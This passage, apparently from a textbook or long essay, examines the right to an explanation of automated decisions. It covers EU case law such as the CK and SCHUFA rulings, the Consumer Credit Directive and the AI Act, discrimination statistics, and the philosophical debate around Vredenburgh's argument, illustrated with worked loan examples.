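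A company cannot meet its duty to explain just by handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judgment doesn't forbid a company to disclose its formula. The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right, since someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively give her view of it or contest it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites earlier legal scholars who had derived a right to explanation from the right to contest in the same way.

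Because of the word "actually", the company had to explain any difference between its real assessment of CK and the "equal weighting" result it had sent her. She could also demand the real assessment, because the right of access covers personal data a company has generated about her.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Nina's company could tell her that with more than five years at her address she would have got 60 for that factor instead of 45, which would have raised her average to exactly 50.

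It could also tell her that she would have passed if she had lived in a neighbourhood worth 35 points. Both statements are true, but a company that gave only the first would leave out the factor on which she scored worst. The judgment limits such omissions, since Nina must be able to understand which data the company used, but it does not require the company to rank them. Counterfactuals can also be unstable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites research showing that small changes in a person's data can produce a different explanation, and that a developer can deliberately train a model to behave this way.

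### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that member states may not decide the outcome in advance with a general rule like this. A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

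Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin, where the court let judges use COMPAS scores although the company kept its weights secret. In CK's case, a judge could look at the formula and at other people's scores even if CK could not. She would then have to trust the judge's check rather than the company. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

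### When a score is a decision

The CJEU paused CK's case until it had decided an earlier one on which hers partly depended, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a customer because of his SCHUFA score, and he asked the agency how it had calculated the score. An agency could reply that it had only supplied a probability and that the lender had made the decision, while the lender might not know how the agency had reached the number. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR's duties therefore fall on the agency, which has the information. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

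### Two newer rights

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the rights to an explanation in two later EU laws. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers assessments of whether someone can repay a loan, and Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to that law, including recruitment and credit scoring systems.

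| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role of the computer** | Makes the decision alone | Processes personal data in the assessment | Supplies output on which the decision is based |
| **Who must explain** | Whoever made the automated decision, including a credit agency | The lender | The organization using the system |
| **What they must explain** | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
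| **Applies in December 2026** | Yes, since May 2018 | Yes, since 20 November 2026 | Uncertain |

The newer rights close a gap in the GDPR, which does not give the same right to someone whose case a person has meaningfully reviewed. If a bank employee considers a score along with other evidence, Article 22 may not apply, but the borrower can still ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review under the Consumer Credit Directive. However, the directive and the AI Act place the duty to explain decisions on the organization that uses the model, which may have bought it from someone else. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organization that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

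The two rights also have different start dates. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that member states had to write the directive into national law by November 2025 and apply it a year later, so borrowers have had this right for about two weeks. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for the annex's high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that rule, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before the rule applies.

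The uncertainty matters less for borrowers than for job applicants. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. By the same reasoning, Article 86 may add little where the GDPR applies. It would mainly help people such as job applicants whom a recruiter rejects after reading a computer's ranking.

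The GDPR may also change. European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban on automated decisions, with some exceptions, rather than as a right to object that each person has to exercise. According to Rijo, the Commission has tried to change that reading.

### Explanations as a regulatory fiction

Górski doubts that any of these rights will help consumers if companies meet them with the usual technical methods, which developers mostly use to improve their models. In tests he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages with the most influential words highlighted. A borrower who receives a list of weights may be no better off, though the lender can claim to have complied. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect.

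He would replace technical explanation with the kind of justification we expect from a judge. We expect her to set out the facts and the law and show how her conclusion follows from them, not to report which neurons fired as she decided. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply say that she consulted one. Similarly, a bank that buys a score should say which facts about the borrower it considered, why they are relevant to repayment, and which legal or contractual rules it applied.

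A duty to justify would have required Ofqual to tell Maya why earlier pupils' results should count towards her A-level grade, as well as how they affected it.

A judge's written reasons may not be what moved her, but another court can decide whether they support the result. The danger is that a lender could also write a persuasive justification for a refusal that really depended on something else. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications from the details of a case and the output of technical methods, supported by logical rules, but acknowledges that such models present false information as fact. The CJEU's insistence on the principles "actually applied" is a partial safeguard, because a justification that misdescribes the method would breach it. A borrower therefore needs both an accurate account of what the model did and a defence of why the lender relied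 on it.

The CJEU has already rejected the worst examples Górski complains of, such as a bare formula. Before its ruling, some national courts had asked for little more than general information. The Amsterdam court of appeal, for instance, required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases, which would not tell Nina that her neighbourhood was worth 20 points in her own case.

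Other researchers see a similar gap between the law and the available methods. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors, among other fields. It found that each field requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods fully satisfy none of them. The methods fall short especially on correctness (whether the explanation matches the model) and on indicating how confident one can be in it. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

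*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that technical explanations alone do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest a decision. It adds that automating a decision may be questionable if the organization cannot give people enough support to challenge it. *An uninterpretable right* goes further, arguing that legal explanations presuppose causes people can understand and reasons that justify the result, and that most machine learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. This argument seems too strong for a short scorecard, whose designer can defend each factor, but it is a serious objection to using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

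### Discrimination that one letter cannot show

EU law bans discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, including phone contracts. An explanation can expose direct discrimination, where a company treats someone worse because of their sex or origin. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind the factors. If a company told a woman that it would have given her the contract if she were a man, she would have strong evidence for a claim.

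Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose an operator refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Of 100 applicants from the ethnic majority, 80 meet the requirement, compared with 40 of 100 from a minority. The operator sends everyone it refuses the same accurate letter, explaining that two years would have been enough. The letter would be identical if 80 of the minority applicants had met the requirement, because it depends only on the rule and the applicant's own record, while the disadvantage also depends on everyone else's records.

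Even if the people refused found one another and compared letters, they could not work out each group's refusal rate, because the letters do not show how many people the operator accepted. They might count 20 letters to majority applicants and 60 to minority applicants. If 100 people from each group had applied, the refusal rates would be 20% and 60%. But if 200 majority and 600 minority applicants had applied, both rates would be 10%.

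An explanation may also be wrong, because a company can manipulate some technical explanation methods to hide what a model uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness is "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

### Who may hold the group data

Comparing refusal rates between groups, such as women and men, requires knowing each applicant's group and the decision. Testing for equalized odds or predictive parity also requires knowing who would have paid. The list of scores that CK's expert requested was meant for checking the calculation, so it would have included neither the applicants' groups nor their payments.

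The GDPR generally bans the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This ban does not cover sex or age. A credit agency can therefore often test its scores for gaps between women and men, but it usually lacks the data to run the same test for ethnic origin. Amsterdam could compare applicants by nationality, which the ban does not cover either, but nationality is a poor guide to the ethnic origin of people born in the Netherlands. The ban protects people from companies that would misuse such data, but it also makes ethnic discrimination harder to find.

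The AI Act makes a limited exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic records, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The exception doesn't give rejected applicants or campaign groups any data. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, but they can't obtain records of ethnic origin that the company never kept.

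### No fixed statistical criterion

EU discrimination law does not adopt any of the statistical fairness criteria as a general test. Courts usually begin by comparing the share of each group that a rule excludes, which resembles statistical parity. In the Seymour-Smith case of 1999, the CJEU considered a British requirement that employees work for two years before they could claim unfair dismissal. When the government introduced the requirement, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The judges thought this gap was not considerable on its face, but that a smaller gap could suggest discrimination if it persisted for a long time. They set no percentage at which a gap becomes unlawful.

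Even if the gap is large enough, the company can justify the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. American lenders had to defend a disparate impact in much the same way until July 2026. The operator in the example would have to show that a short time at an address predicts missed payments, and that a rule excluding fewer minority applicants would not work as well. Payment records and calibration would be relevant evidence. A company can therefore comply with the law without meeting every criterion at once, despite the impossibility proofs, but it can't know in advance which gap a court will accept.

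Other EU laws on automated decisions do not set a numerical standard for fairness. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify which rates must be equal. *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents a paper that covers four EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and starts from the premise that the legal meaning of "fairness" remains unclear.

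Discrimination law gives people some help when they cannot see a company's reasons. In the Danfoss case of 1989, men at a Danish company earned on average nearly 7% more than women, under a pay system that employees could not understand. The CJEU ruled that if a woman shows such a difference across a relatively large number of employees, and the system is totally opaque, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. In the Meister case of 2012, the court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. A customer in CK's position who suspected sex discrimination could try the same argument against a secret score. Under Danfoss, though, she would first need average scores for a large number of women and men, and probably only the company that calculated the scores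 would have that data.

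## Vredenburgh's moral argument for a right to explanation, and its critics

The GDPR gave CK a legal claim to an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people deserve one even where no law grants it. One of her examples is a secret, complicated model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used the results to help decide whom to fire, and those who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Her argument also applies to decisions made by people, as when officials in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest Josef K. and have him executed without ever telling him the charge.

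### The argument

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may choose to do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest against a threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would. Its cost must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. Her argument therefore needs four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they are subject to powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
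2. Secret or very complicated decision-making threatens this interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities: representation, which is having a say in the rules; agency, which is planning ahead and meeting the rules; and accountability, which is getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. Agency depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to spend years meeting a bank's conditions if nobody will correct a mistaken refusal.

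Vredenburgh limits the right to explanation to institutions where some people have authority over others. Their officials can abuse that authority and know little about the interests of the people affected. A bank can count as unavoidable because people need credit to carry out their plans, even though it forces nobody to borrow. She argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can advocate for themselves. For example, punishing someone is legitimate only if they had the chance to obey the rule.

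One objection to the third premise is that evidence of unfairness might be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for low-skilled jobs, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint although no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had a case. Similarly, an applicant who learns that her credit score cost her a job may not realize that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful measure of trustworthiness.

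### One refused loan

Suppose Ruth runs a beach café and in January asks her bank for a loan with repayments of £500 a month. She earns £6,000 a month from April to September and £2,000 a month for the rest of the year. The bank refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 20% of their income over the past three months, because people whose income has recently fallen often miss payments. Ruth's repayments would be 12.5% of her income over the whole year but 25% of her income over the past three months, so the bank turns her down.

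If the bank tells her nothing more, Ruth can only guess. She might spend a year paying off a credit card that made no difference, then apply again the following January and get the same answer. The explanations that Vredenburgh has in mind would help her in three ways:

| Ability | What Ruth needs to know | What she can then do |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | The rule, and what generally helps people keep up repayments | Apply in July, ask for repayments of £400 a month or find winter work |
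| **Accountability** | The rule, and why the bank thinks it appropriate in her case | Send three years of accounts to show that her income is seasonal and has not fallen |
| **Representation** | The rule, and the bank's reasons for having it | Join other seasonal traders in asking the bank to use yearly income |

For agency, Vredenburgh wants causal explanations, which describe what makes people more likely to repay and not just what would change the model's output. Ruth could pass the test by having a friend pay money into her business for three months, but that would not make her better able to repay. For the other two abilities, Vredenburgh wants normative explanations, which give the rule and the main reasons in its favour. A counterfactual explanation, such as "£2,500 a month would have been enough", would help Ruth plan but not object, because it leaves out why the bank looks only at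 recent income.

Ruth does not need to know what a particular employee was thinking. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian government algorithm that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with irregular work. Once campaigners publicized this general method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

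Vredenburgh also thinks people should have free help from experts, because nobody has time to study every institution that affects them. Caseworkers used to give this help to welfare claimants in Indiana. After the state automated the process, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to ask which document or signature was missing.

### Reasons and error rates

Suppose another bank uses a secret model that satisfies equalized odds for seasonal and salaried workers. The bank wrongly refuses 10% of the reliable applicants in each group. A reliable café owner whom it refuses can't find out why, or what she could do about it. By Vredenburgh's argument, the bank violates her right to an explanation even though its error rates are equal across the two groups.

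Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque system if the stakes are high, it distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. She is more flexible about benefits such as jobs, where it may be enough that all applicants are equally able to understand the criteria. She suggests treating credit as an entitlement, because a single loan decision usually matters more than a single hiring decision. Even then, applicants need a less detailed personal explanation if lenders use a variety of scoring models.

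Even if Ruth's bank fully explains its three-month rule, the rule probably still refuses a larger share of reliable seasonal workers than of reliable salaried ones. The explanation would satisfy Ruth's right but would not make the rule fair. Vredenburgh considers the right to explanation one of several protections that people need together.

She also suggests a way to combine reasons with group statistics. In American employment law, as she describes it, a troubling statistical pattern obliges an employer to justify its hiring practice. Regulators have used a rule of thumb that a group's hiring rate should be more than 80% of the highest group's. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Unequal error rates could likewise oblige a bank to give reasons, even though they wouldn't prove that it was unfair. If Hedden is right that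 unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, the bank may have a good explanation. The free experts could also help, since they see many refusals and could notice such a pattern.

### Whether there is such a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that the most popular versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from them. They consider rights to explanations of single decisions and of whole automated systems, and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify their rules to everyone subject to them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

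Ruth would still need a right to an explanation even if she could have another employee decide her case afresh. That employee would apply the same rule to the same three months, and Ruth would not know to send her accounts. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal, and that people can't make use of an appeals process unless they know whether they should appeal.

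The argument from rarity is harder to assess. A bank can't explain only the unjustified refusals, because if it knew which those were, it could reverse them. However, the case for explaining every refusal is weaker if audits would catch nearly all the mistakes anyway. Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar uses of science in public policy. This objection doesn't affect Vredenburgh, because the right she defends applies to human bureaucracies as well.

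Others doubt that adequate explanations are available. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather face the trade-offs directly.

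Vredenburgh anticipates this problem. An accurate explanation of a complex model may be too difficult to use, while a simple one may be wrong and give people an illusion of understanding. She therefore requires only a high-level description of how the model's inputs relate to its outputs, with experts to help people use it. For complex models, she relies on methods such as training a simple model to imitate the complex one, and she considers such explanations possible and cheap.

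This is the weakest part of her argument. Balagopalan and colleagues found that such imitations can be much less accurate for some groups, whose members would then more often waste effort contesting a rule the bank had not applied. This problem does not arise if the bank uses a readable rule, as Ruth's bank does. The argument therefore supports interpretable models better than it supports post-hoc explanations.

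### Human officials and machines

Human decisions can be opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, quote a researcher who thinks that loan decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds of a meeting, so a well-dressed young person has a better chance than an unshaven one. People are also often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues worry that regulators hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that people apply this double standard because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

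Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation and object only to demands for a model's inner workings. They argue that officials who explain a decision usually give a few sentences about the main factors, and that more technical detail may not help anyone. Vredenburgh's view is similar, since she also asks for the rule and its justification instead of a full record of how the decision was made.

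In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill defends a higher standard for machines even if they are already as transparent as people. Hidden human reasoning is fairly stable and similar from person to person, so we know roughly how it goes wrong. Models learn from different data, have different objectives and change quickly. They may therefore discriminate in new ways that plausible explanations could conceal.

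Amsterdam's experience gives Hill some support, because the first version of its welfare model and its caseworkers had roughly opposite biases. But the city found both biases by counting the mistakes each made, so the danger he describes may be a better argument for testing models than for explaining them.

### The cost in accuracy

Explanations may benefit the people who want to contest a decision at the expense of others. The philosopher Alex London, whom Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes, argues that choosing an explainable medical system over a more accurate one can harm patients whose diseases go undiagnosed. A bank could make a similar argument about loans. Suppose a secret model wrongly refuses 5 of every 100 reliable applicants, and a readable one wrongly refuses 8. If half of those 8 people use the bank's reasons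 to get their refusals overturned, only 4 wrongful refusals remain, which is fewer than with the secret model. If only a quarter succeed, 6 remain. (This assumes that nobody can successfully challenge the secret model.)

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should often want explanations, because an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those given a model that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate.

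These experiments show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that counterfactuals and lists of influential features have made little difference in most studies, although a few explanations designed to make a model's answer easier to check reduced overreliance. He also reports that researchers have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the loss in the loan example may not occur.

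Buijsman proposes making sure that someone can explain each decision, even if nobody can explain the model. He describes a health insurance company whose model automatically pays the claims that score highest. An employee examines all the others without the model's help, so a person can explain every rejection. Ruth's bank could do the same with loans. But if the model automatically approved 80% of salaried applicants and only 40% of seasonal ones, seasonal workers would face more questions and longer delays, so the bank would still have to compare the groups.

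Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that in some decisions the conflict with accuracy is unavoidable. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it independently. When decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go along, as a publisher might when choosing novels, a duty to give such explanations would make their decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may justify detailed explanations in particular cases. Their objection is weaker when the criteria can be stated in advance, as with a bank's lending rule.

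Other writers value explanations for more than their effect on accuracy. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that opaque decisions make it harder for people to shape their own lives. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base rights to explanation in court on the value of being able to contest a decision.

### Duties of consideration

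Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, focus on how an institution decides. They argue that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration", which concern both what they believe about a person and how they act on those beliefs. Using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. If Ruth's bank did not understand its own model, it could not tell whether a low winter income was a good reason to refuse a café owner. It would arguably have failed to consider her properly even if she never asked why.

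One might conclude that institutions owe people justified decisions but not understandable ones. A bank that had carefully checked its reasons could then do its duty without telling Ruth anything. Vredenburgh would object that Ruth could neither check the bank's judgement nor plan around it. But the two views often agree in practice, since Grant and colleagues also consider these violations a weighty reason against using opaque systems, and a bank that does not know its own reasons can't give them to Ruth.

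### The moral weight of perceived fairness

Buijsman quotes the philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie, who think that "perceptions of procedural justice should be taken seriously". What an institution must do to take these perceptions seriously depends on why they matter.

If people's perceptions matter as evidence, the institution should find out whether they are accurate. The complaints about the Apple Card were a good reason to investigate, although the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. But perceptions are poor evidence about error rates because, as Wang and colleagues found, they depend heavily on whether the decision was favourable.

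Perceptions of unfairness also have consequences. People who expect a bank to treat them unfairly may not apply for a loan, and feeling unjustly treated is distressing whether or not the feeling is accurate. Zerilli and colleagues point out that even a rough idea of the reasons for a decision can make people trust the process.

It is less clear that perceived fairness has any moral weight beyond this. Suppose two banks refuse the same people under the same rule. One gives accurate reasons, which annoy many applicants. The other sends a soothing but false explanation, and its applicants rate it as fairer. The second bank seems to have wronged its customers further, because they now accept refusals they might have overturned. Yet if perceived fairness were valuable in itself, the bank would have done something right by earning higher ratings. Someone could reply that the ratings are still good,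 though outweighed by the deceit. But it is hard to see what is good about them apart from the customers' peace of mind.

Informed opinions carry more weight under Vredenburgh's premise about representation. If people should have a say in the rules, their view that a factor should not count matters even if it is not evidence of a mistake. She compares this with American government agencies, which publish their reasons for a proposed rule when they ask for comments, because people who don't know the reasons can't respond meaningfully. Amsterdam's Participation Council had seen Smart Check's features and bias analysis before it objected, so its advice had this kind of weight.

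The public rejected the 2020 A-level grades for different reasons. Some people objected to the use of schools' past results, and the government had reason to listen to them even if the model predicted well. Others objected to a widening gap between rich and poor pupils that Ofqual's main measure did not show. A fairness rating would not distinguish between these objections, so an institution needs to explain its rule before asking people what they think is wrong with it.
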